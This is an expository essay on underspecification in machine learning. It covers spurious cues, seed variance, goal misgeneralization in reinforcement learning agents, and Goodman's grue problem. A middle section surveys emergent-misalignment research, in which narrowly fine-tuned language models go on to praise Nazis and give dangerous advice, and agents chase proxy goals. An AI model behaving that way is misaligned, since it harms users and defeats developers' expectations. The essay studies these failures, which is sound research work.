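Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, but a few stand on sand, so the data contain a little information about animal and background separately. People must also judge which answers are correct on unusual images. Most would say that a cow on a beach is still a cow, so the label should depend on shape. But *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that for traffic signs, putting colour or texture before shape would be sensible.

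The network receives pixels, not separate inputs for "background" and "shape", so a property that never varies in training may share its pixels with one that matters. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, added a line to one colour channel of every image in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The line was the same for every class, so it was effectively frozen. When they made it brighter at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, fell by at least 27 percent. A network can ignore x1 by giving it no weight, but it can't ignore the line that way without losing the part of the picture underneath.

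### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its current name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can still behave very differently outside that domain.

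In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary held-out images and on corrupted versions of the same images.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
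| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The models' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. This agrees with the small-scale result that changing the seed can change which interpolator a Transformer reaches. It is weaker evidence about which interpolators training tends to reach. All 50 models lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated images, and the differences between seeds are small compared with that loss. The loss could come from a tendency that all the runs share, or pixelated images could just be harder to classify.

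A genetic example from the same work is closer to the theory, because its variables are given in advance. Linear models predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models using different choices of variants from the clusters. The models were about equally accurate on British participants in a large health database, but their accuracy varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. This is almost the earlier case of x1 = x2, except that the researchers chose between the inputs before training.

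Teney and colleagues proposed measuring underspecification using the largest set of models that all have low error on training and validation data but disagree with one another on nearly every input from outside the training distribution. The *degree of underspecification* is the volume of that set as a share of all the models available. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for yes-or-no labels, because two models can disagree on every input, but a third must agree with one of them each time. In practice, Teney and colleagues train several copies of a network together and penalize them for responding to the same features. The more copies that can still fit the data, the more underspecified the task is. When they trained three copies to answer questions about pictures, the copies gave the same answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the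 picture.

A large spread between seeds can also be a warning sign in Transformers. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found huge differences between seeds on some arithmetic and symbol tasks, and they suggest that underspecification is the reason. The differences disappeared when they replaced the network's fixed nonlinear functions with ones tuned to each task. On a copying task where the weights were trained on sequences of at most 10 symbols, tuning these functions on sequences of up to 15 also improved accuracy on sequences of 16 to 20. Functions tuned for one task mostly failed to help on others, so they work as an assumption about one kind of target. On the copying task, part of that assumption came from examples longer than those used to train the weights.

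### Why a network uses a cue it doesn't need

Nagarajan and colleagues used linear classifiers to study why a classifier would use the background even when shape alone is enough to tell cows from camels. Given enough time, gradient descent on a standard classification loss approaches the *max-margin* classifier. Of all the classifiers whose output has the right sign and a size of at least 1 on every training example, this one has the smallest weights, so it's the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution.

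Suppose each image has a shape score and a background score, both 1 for a typical cow and -1 for a typical camel, with weights a and s. Fitting a typical image requires a + s ≥ 1, and fitting one with the wrong background requires a - s ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 1 and s = 0, so one cow on sand and one camel on grass are enough to remove the background from the solution. Without them, the two scores are equal on every image and each gets a weight of 1/2. This account is incomplete, because real classifiers use backgrounds even when the data contain many such exceptions.

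One missing piece is that some examples are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit a data set grow with its size, probably because larger sets contain more of the rare, difficult cases. Images with the usual background form the larger group, so they tend to include the hardest ones. Suppose the hardest image with a typical background has a shape score of 1, and the hardest with the wrong background has a score of 3. The requirements become

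a + s ≥ 1 and 3a - s ≥ 1.

A classifier that uses only shape needs a = 1. Setting a = s = 1/2 also satisfies both constraints, and its sum of squares is 1/2 instead of 1. The max-margin classifier minimizes this sum, so it relies on the background as much as on the shape and outputs 0 for a hard cow on sand.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew* and prove a lower bound on the weight given to the background. Let r be the weight norm needed to fit the smaller group by shape alone, divided by the norm needed to fit everything by shape alone. The background weight is at least 1 - 2√r. If r = 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the background changes the output by at least 1.6, enough to reverse the answer on any example that only just meets the margin.

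A second cause is that training is slow to reach the max-margin classifier. In the simple version with equally hard images, that classifier ignores the background even if 90 percent of the images have the usual one. But early in training every image counts about equally, so the majority increases s. With an exponential loss, s soon settles near ln(9)/2, or about 1.1, while a keeps growing logarithmically with training time. The ratio s/a falls to 0.2 after about 400 units of time but takes about 100,000 to reach 0.1. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew* and prove that the decay is this slow in general.

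To look for the second effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched its class and one with a cue that didn't. They then made another data set by repeating the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an example doesn't change which weights fit the data, so the max-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the repeated data were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than those trained on the original data, both on handwritten digits and, with a ResNet, on CIFAR10.

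These results extend the small-scale theory by showing that a learner that prefers small weights can depend on an unneeded cue even when some training examples contradict it, because the cue lets it fit the other examples with smaller weights. But the theorems cover only linear classifiers, and other causes may matter more in practice. *Feature contamination* (2024) argues that it remains unclear how much spurious correlations contribute to real failures, and that networks also learn features with no correlation to the label. The earlier averaging argument doesn't rule this out, because image classifiers have neither a fixed first layer nor training data that cover every setting of the irrelevant variables.

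### Fine-tuning on one subject

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If all the examples are about medicine, the subject is a frozen variable. Let t be 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, and let C be some change in the model's behaviour that fits the examples. Then

original model + C and original model + tC

give the same answers throughout training. The first changes the model everywhere and the second only in medicine.

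Language models often end up closer to the first. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original 2025 finding that models trained to write insecure code in answer to programming requests went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It also happens in small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on harmful medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 38.9, 50.7 and 41.7 percent of the time, respectively, in their general test.

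Here the model largely ignores the frozen variable, which is unwanted because a developer who trains a model on bad medical advice would at least expect the damage to stay within medicine. In most of the small tasks, the worry was instead that a model would use a frozen variable it should have ignored.

A difference in degree may explain this. The narrow solution contains the product tC, so the model has to detect the subject and combine it with the change, whereas the general solution needs only C. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) makes a related argument about gradients in models that handle both images and text. When all the training answers draw on the same small vocabulary, shifting the output towards those words regardless of the input lowers the loss on every example, so gradient descent keeps increasing the shift. This resembles the first phase of training in linear networks, when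 the output bias fits the constant. The paper offers the argument as motivation, not as a proof about full-size models.

There is also some direct evidence that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that found it much easier on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reach a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved better on general questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as the number of test questions grew. This fits a strong bias toward the general solution, though the experiment covers only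 one data set and one way of steering the training.

However, the change learned in the general solution fades with distance from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful for more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with -0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The fit of a Gaussian kernel also fades when a frozen input moves away from its training value.

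Li and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning data hold format constant as well as subject, and that the models' behavior depends on that format. They rewrote data sets in a different format without changing the content, for example by turning medical questions and answers into code-completion tasks. On average, this cut the misalignment rate on the standard questions by 52.5 percent.

This helps to reconcile two findings about the models' internals. In Haseeb and Tahir's experiment, the three fine-tuned models shared three of their five most important attention components, and restoring the original model's contribution in all five reduced the financial model's misalignment from 50.7 to 12.5 percent. Li and colleagues found that the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar for medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical) but unrelated for medical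 advice and insecure code (-0.04). Haseeb and Tahir's three data sets all consist of advice, so the shared components may reflect that format as much as misalignment in general.

### What happens when the subject varies

The fully general solution, a change that applies everywhere, no longer fits once the training data includes ordinary examples from other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25 percent for one trained on 90 percent. The models had learned something like tC, where t is any resemblance to a coding task.

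In another of their data sets, every example was a recipe, but only some of the recipes were for fish, so "fish" varied and "recipe" was frozen. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. After training on 20 percent fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to depend on fish, which varied in the data, and it carried the behaviour over to conversations that weren't about recipes. The low-degree account predicts this pattern. The rates are low, though, and only 4.3 and 1.4 percent of answers to two other sea-themed questions were misaligned.

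These measurements are also sensitive to experimental details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch models between aligned and misaligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates vary substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and describes the reason for such broad generalization as an open question. The small-scale theory offers a plausible reason for the direction of the effect but doesn't predict the rates, and nobody has derived the preference in a full-size language model.

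### A coin that never moved

The last case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" both earned the full reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal.

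The wall was also correlated with the coin, and two components of the agent learned different things from the same experience. The component that estimated future reward had learned to associate reward with the wall. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The component that chose moves had learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

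CoinRun clearly supports the claim that tied variables leave the goal undetermined, but not a particular rule for choosing between them. On two-valued inputs, the minimum-profile interpolator splits the weight evenly between tied variables, whereas the CoinRun agent relied almost entirely on one. In another game, agents trained with a yellow line as the reward were tested with a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time, favouring colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn whichever goal is easier for them, which is reasonable but hard to check without a separate measure of what's easy.

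Agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere in the level. A similar change was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The cheese was in the top right corner at first, and agents kept heading there until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

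*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may still learn a substitute goal when a few training levels separate it from the true one. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most α on average. If training stops whenever the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with that agent. The paper proves that this problem does not arise if training instead minimizes the worst shortfall over all levels, because an opponent who picks the levels can keep choosing ones where the substitute fails. In the experiments, practical versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training, although they sometimes failed too. The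 method needs access to levels that separate the goals, and a correct reward in them, so it works by extending training to the unseen domain.

Agents may also learn the substitute goal before the right one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent in a grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left. Later it headed for the corner and collected the cheese if that was on the way, and in the final stage it went directly to the cheese. They measured the complexity of each strategy by the *local learning coefficient*, which is low when a large region of parameter settings around a solution performs almost as well. The coefficient rose sharply at each change of strategy. This is evidence of a preference,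 like the one described earlier, for functions that occupy a large share of parameter space, but here the preference was overcome because the simpler strategy could fail in two thirds of the episodes. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the agent would have had no reason to leave the second stage.

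## Whether "simplest" depends on how the inputs are written

Calling "go to the corner" a simpler strategy than "go to the cheese" assumes some way of describing the grid, and ranking interpolators by simplicity also assumes a way of describing their inputs. When each input takes two values, we can change the description without changing the data, and this can change which interpolator is simplest.

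### Two notations for one data set

Suppose x1 = 1 throughout training and the label always equals x2. Define z = x1x2. The pairs (x1, x2) and (x1, z) contain the same information, because multiplying z by x1 gives x1²x2 = x2.

| x1 | x2 | z | In training? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | -1 | -1 | yes | -1 |
| -1 | 1 | -1 | no | unknown |
| -1 | -1 | 1 | no | unknown |

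The columns x2 and z = x1x2 are identical on the training rows, so a training file looks the same whichever of them it contains. The minimum-profile interpolator is x2 when the inputs are written as x1 and x2, but z when they are written as x1 and z. Each of these functions is a single variable in one notation and a product in the other, and they give opposite answers whenever x1 = -1.

The output of a learner biased toward low degree also depends on how the inputs are written. For example, when the random features model with 15 inputs and the simplified costs used earlier is trained on a file with the column x2, it outputs 0.875 at x1 = -1, x2 = 1. When it is trained on a file with z instead, it outputs -0.875 for the same case. If the file contains both columns, they are tied, and the minimum-profile interpolator is (x2 + z)/2, which outputs 0 whenever x1 = -1.

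Even whether a function ignores x1 depends on how the inputs are written. Suppose x1 and x2 each take the values ±1, and let z = x1x2. Flipping x1 with x2 held fixed leaves the function x2 unchanged, but flipping x1 with z held fixed reverses its sign. Calling a dependence on x1 spurious therefore requires specifying which other variables stay fixed.

More inputs allow many more notations. With 15 inputs, let z equal x2 when x1 = 1 and x2·g when x1 = -1, where g is any function of the other 13 inputs that takes only the values 1 and -1. There are 2^8192 choices of g, and each gives a complete description of the inputs in which the simplest fit is the single variable z.

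### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the mid-twentieth century and called it the new riddle of induction. Something is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped.

In the Boolean case, let x1 = 1 for stones examined before t and -1 for all others, and let x2 = 1 for green and -1 for blue. Then z = 1 means grue and z = -1 means bleen. Suppose a classifier must learn which stones to accept from examples that were all examined before t, so that time is the frozen variable, and the correct answer in these examples is always to accept green stones and reject blue ones. "Accept green" and "accept grue" both fit every example, but they give opposite answers for every stone first examined later.

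In Goodman's own example, every emerald examined so far is green, and the task is to predict the colour of the next one. As functions of x1, "all emeralds are green" is the constant 1 and "all emeralds are grue" is x1. This is the constant-label problem from earlier. For an emerald first examined after t, the model b + w·x1, trained with b and w starting at zero, outputs 0, halfway between green and blue.

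The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his argument that "grue" can't be ruled out for mentioning a date, because whether "grue" or "green" mentions one depends on which words a language starts with. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" must define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen". This has the same form as our definition of "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue", just as x2 = x1z has the same form as z = x1x2. So we can't determine which words are fit for prediction from their grammar or definitions.

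Norton (2004) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that only this symmetry was new, since philosophers had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. If the two descriptions are perfectly symmetrical, any method of induction that supports "green" must support "grue" equally.

One can prove a version of this for interpolators. Suppose a criterion gives each function a score that doesn't change when the unseen patterns are shuffled, and exactly one interpolator has the best score. Shuffling that interpolator's unseen outputs produces an interpolator with the same score, which must therefore be the same function. So its output is the same at every unseen pattern. On two-valued inputs, the smallest norm with equal weights is such a criterion, and the interpolator it selects outputs 0 at every unseen pattern. Any criterion that selects one interpolator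 and predicts different labels for different unseen inputs must use scores that depend on how the inputs are written.

### Entrenchment, natural kinds and outside facts

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so a hypothesis about green overrides a conflicting one about grue with the same record of success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if neither word is better entrenched, Goodman's rules count both hypotheses as "nonprojectible", and neither supports a prediction.

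This verdict applies to the Boolean table taken by itself, where x2 and z are just made-up letters. It changes if x2 is a quantity that people have long recorded and used. A network trained from scratch has no history of using x2, but the designer who chose that column does.

Entrenchment describes how people choose their categories but doesn't explain why old categories should give true predictions. Goodman did not think a deeper justification was available, but he did think the categories mattered. In an essay in *Partisan Review*, Goodman (1984) wrote that an induction with the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion is true.

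Quine proposed restricting induction to *natural kinds*, groupings that belong to our wider science, such as green things but not grue things. In the Boolean case, this restriction can favour either variable. Suppose x2 is the sign a voltmeter displays, x1 records whether the leads are the usual way round, and the label is the battery's polarity. Reversing the leads flips the displayed sign, so the correct rule is x1x2. Here z is the natural property, although its formula in the recorded columns is longer.

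A Bayesian can give "grue" a low probability in advance. The training examples never change the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities, because both predict every training label with certainty, so the preference comes entirely from the starting odds. If x2 starts out 99 times as probable as x1x2, it is still 99 times as probable after a million examples with x1 = 1.

Norton doubts that the symmetry is ever perfect when the two hypotheses really differ. If all lengths and durations doubled overnight and all masses halved, an emerald that had reflected light at 550 terahertz would reflect it at 275. Leaving gravity aside, nobody could detect the change, because every measuring device would change as well. Norton concludes that saying the change happened and saying it didn't are two descriptions of the same facts, so a method of induction shouldn't have to choose between them. In ordinary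 cases, facts outside the two descriptions break the symmetry. For emeralds, the relevant fact is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour.

For the Boolean table, this reply means looking at how the second column is produced. If x2 and z differ only in name, "the label equals the second column" is one rule, and there is no disagreement. In practice a particular sensor fills the column, which determines what an unseen input means. It doesn't determine whether the label follows the sensor's reading or the reading times x1, and examples with x1 = 1 can't show which. This seems the most useful of the replies for machine learning because a user can learn from it what to look for, though it gives no general rule.

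### Changing units and mixing columns

Replacing x2 by x1x2 is a drastic change of notation. Milder changes, such as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, are routine, and some simplicity criteria select the same interpolator before and after them.

Rescaling and shifting an input doesn't change a polynomial's degree. If x2 = su + m, with s not zero, substituting su + m for x2 can't raise the degree, and neither can substituting back. The same argument applies to any reversible linear mixing of the inputs.

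The degree profile is more sensitive to how the inputs are written, because it compares the sizes of coefficients. In the tied example, where the target is x1 and x1 = x2 in training, it selects (x1 + x2)/2. If the second input is recorded in units that make its numbers ten times as large, it needs a coefficient only a tenth as large to have the same effect on the output. The smallest profile then selects (x1 + 100x2)/101 in the original units, which puts almost all the weight on x2, an input the target does not depend on.

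Mixing columns can make the smallest profile select a function that depends on a frozen input. Suppose the inputs are real numbers, the target is x2, and x1 is frozen at 1, but the file contains x1 and the difference v = x2 - x1. The smallest profile then selects v + 1, which equals x2 - x1 + 1. This function is a linear counterpart of grue and has the same degree as the target.

| Criterion | Rescale one input | Shift one input | Replace x2 by x2 - x1 | Replace x2 by x1x2 |
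|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest degree | same choice | same choice | same choice | can change |
| Smallest profile | can change | same choice if inputs are two-valued | can change | can change |
| Fewest variables | same choice | same choice | can change | can change |
| Smallest norm, equal weights | can change | can change | can change | same choice |

The last column assumes inputs of 1 and -1. On two-valued inputs, the smallest profile doesn't change when all the points shift together, because it agrees with the least interpolant, which doesn't change either. Rescaling every input by the same factor also leaves the smallest profile unchanged, so it is the same whether the values are written as 0 and 1 or as 1 and -1.

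Shifting an input can greatly change what gradient descent learns. If we subtract the training average from a frozen column, a common way of preparing data, the column becomes 0 throughout training. In the model b + w·x1, the gradient of w is then always zero, so a model that starts at zero learns the constant 1 instead of 1/2 + x1/2. The same step nearly corrects the random features model with activation (1 + z)² and real-valued inputs, which gave the frozen input a coefficient close to 2/5. With 15 inputs and a constant label of 1, the minimum-norm solution outputs about 1.09 at the original x1 = -1, compared with about 0.2 without the shift. However, centring the column would also hide a real dependence of the label on x1.

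Program length also depends on notation. To rewrite a formula in x2 as a formula in z, we replace each x2 with x1 × z, which adds two symbols each time. The extra symbols may not matter for long programs, but x2 and x1 × x2 differ in length by only two symbols.

### Discrete values as points on a circle

For inputs with more than two values, Pushkin and colleagues found an encoding that restores the preference for low degree in the sparse regime. They replace the n possible values of an input with n equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. These are the *roots of unity*, e^(2πik/n) for k from 0 to n - 1. For n = 2 they are 1 and -1, so the encoding includes the two-valued case. For n = 4 they are 1, i, -1 and -i. The random weights and biases also become complex, with real and imaginary parts of variance 1/d.

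According to the theorem, the learned function approaches the lowest-degree polynomials that fit the data as the number of features, and then the number of inputs, goes to infinity. This holds if the target uses only a fixed number of inputs and the activation meets a regularity condition.

The proof relies on rotation. Let ω = e^(2πi/n), so that multiplying by ω moves a point one step round the circle.

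1. A feature depends on an input xj only through xj times the complex conjugate of its weight wj. Rotating both xj and wj by one step leaves that product unchanged.
2. The random weight is equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution.
3. Rotating wj multiplies the coefficient of a term containing xj^k by ω^(-k).
4. Take two terms with different powers of xj, k and m. The average of one coefficient times the conjugate of the other must equal itself times ω^(m-k). That factor isn't 1, so the average is zero.

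Different terms are therefore uncorrelated, and each has its own penalty, which grows like d^k for a term of degree k. With n = 2, one step of rotation is the change of sign used in the earlier proof. For integer values such as -1, 0 and 1, the only symmetry is a change of sign, which separates odd powers from even ones but can't separate x2² from the constant. The correlation between x2² and the constant led the model to use the frozen input.

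The theorem describes a limit, and convergence can be slow. One example has the activation (1 + z)², at least three values per input, a constant label and x1 frozen at 1. The coefficient of x1 in the minimum-norm solution is then about 0.27 with 15 inputs, 0.07 with 100 and 0.008 with 1,000. If the inputs take integer values instead, the coefficient stays near 0.4 however many inputs there are.

The new encoding also changes which functions have low degree. With n = 3, the integers 0, 1 and -1 become 1, ω and ω². If u is the complex version of an input, the integer is i(u² - u)/√3, which has degree 2. In the earlier task, the target was the integer product x1x2, and at least one of the two inputs equalled 1 in training. With integer inputs, x1 + x2 - 1 was the only interpolator of lowest degree. With complex inputs, the lowest degree is 2, and adding any constant multiple of (u1 - ω)(u2 -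 ω) to an interpolator of that degree gives another. The theorem still holds, but it no longer determines which interpolator is selected.

Pushkin and colleagues leave open whether the encoding is useful in applications. It suits targets that add angles, such as arithmetic on a clock face, where the product u1u2 represents the sum of two positions. It would make no difference to their Transformer, because the model receives each value as a symbol with its own learned vector.

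### Whether simplicity is a reason to trust a fit

Many researchers explain the success of neural networks by a preference for simple functions, which they call Occam's razor. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine this explanation in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. It is meant to account for *benign interpolation*, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks can also fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so an inability to fit other labels can't be why they predict well on real ones.

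The usual explanation has three steps:

1. Many functions fit the data, and the training algorithm has a built-in tendency towards some of them, such as those with a small norm.
2. This tendency is a preference for simple functions.
3. Simple functions predict better.

The first step is supported by good evidence and has been proved for linear models. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the third step has no comparable support, and that using the word "simple" makes this hard to notice.

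Classical learning theory connects prediction with the simplicity of a whole class of functions. A class is simple in this sense if its members can't fit arbitrary labels. When a learner chooses from such a class, its training error is probably close to its error on new data from the same source. The individual members can be arbitrarily complicated. The class containing just x2 and x1x2 has two members in either notation, so changing from x2 to z alters which member looks simple but not the size of the class. Conversely, the functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this class has unlimited capacity to fit labels.

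A standard bound shows how little the simplicity of an individual function contributes. Before seeing any data, give each function h on a list a weight p(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 - δ, every function that fits m random examples perfectly has a true error rate of at most

(ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.4 percent for a function of weight 1/2 and about 7 percent for one of weight 2^(-100). But it holds for any weights, including weights that favour the longest formulas. Short formulas get a lower bound only if somebody gave them large weights before seeing the examples.

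Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about modern bounds for networks that compress well. These bounds can be tight for real networks, but only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the problem.

The objection is stronger when part of the input space is missing from training. All these guarantees, like test scores, apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data. If that source always has x1 = 1, even a perfect guarantee does not determine the outputs at x1 = -1.

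Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap and endorse none of them. One could assume that the world itself is simple. That is a very large assumption, and using the success of machine learning as evidence for it would be backwards, since the assumption is supposed to explain that success. Alternatively, people may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or the assumption may hold only in particular fields. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have distinctive statistical regularities that these networks are well suited to find.

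The local version is the most convincing because it is testable. According to this version, a preference for simple functions helps when the target is simple in the same encoding that the learner uses. Teney and colleagues' experiments, which tuned Transformers to single arithmetic or symbol tasks, are consistent with this. The tuned designs learned some of the tasks they were tuned for, such as four-digit addition, two to three times as fast as standard ones, but they mostly failed to help on other arithmetic or symbol tasks. Tuning for English text or computer code brought smaller gains, but these carried over much better to other text and code. The standard design seems to suit language better than arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one kind of simplicity works everywhere.

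How sure a user must be that the encoding is right depends on how error is measured. Suppose the target is x2 with probability p and x1x2 otherwise, and x1 = 1 throughout training. When x1 = -1, a model that learned x2 has an expected squared error of 4(1 - p), while a model that outputs 0 has an error of 1. The simple fit is therefore better only if p is above 3/4, although for a yes-or-no answer anything above 1/2 is enough. Evidence about p has to come from outside the training data, such as knowledge of how the sensor works or results from similar tasks in which x1 varied.
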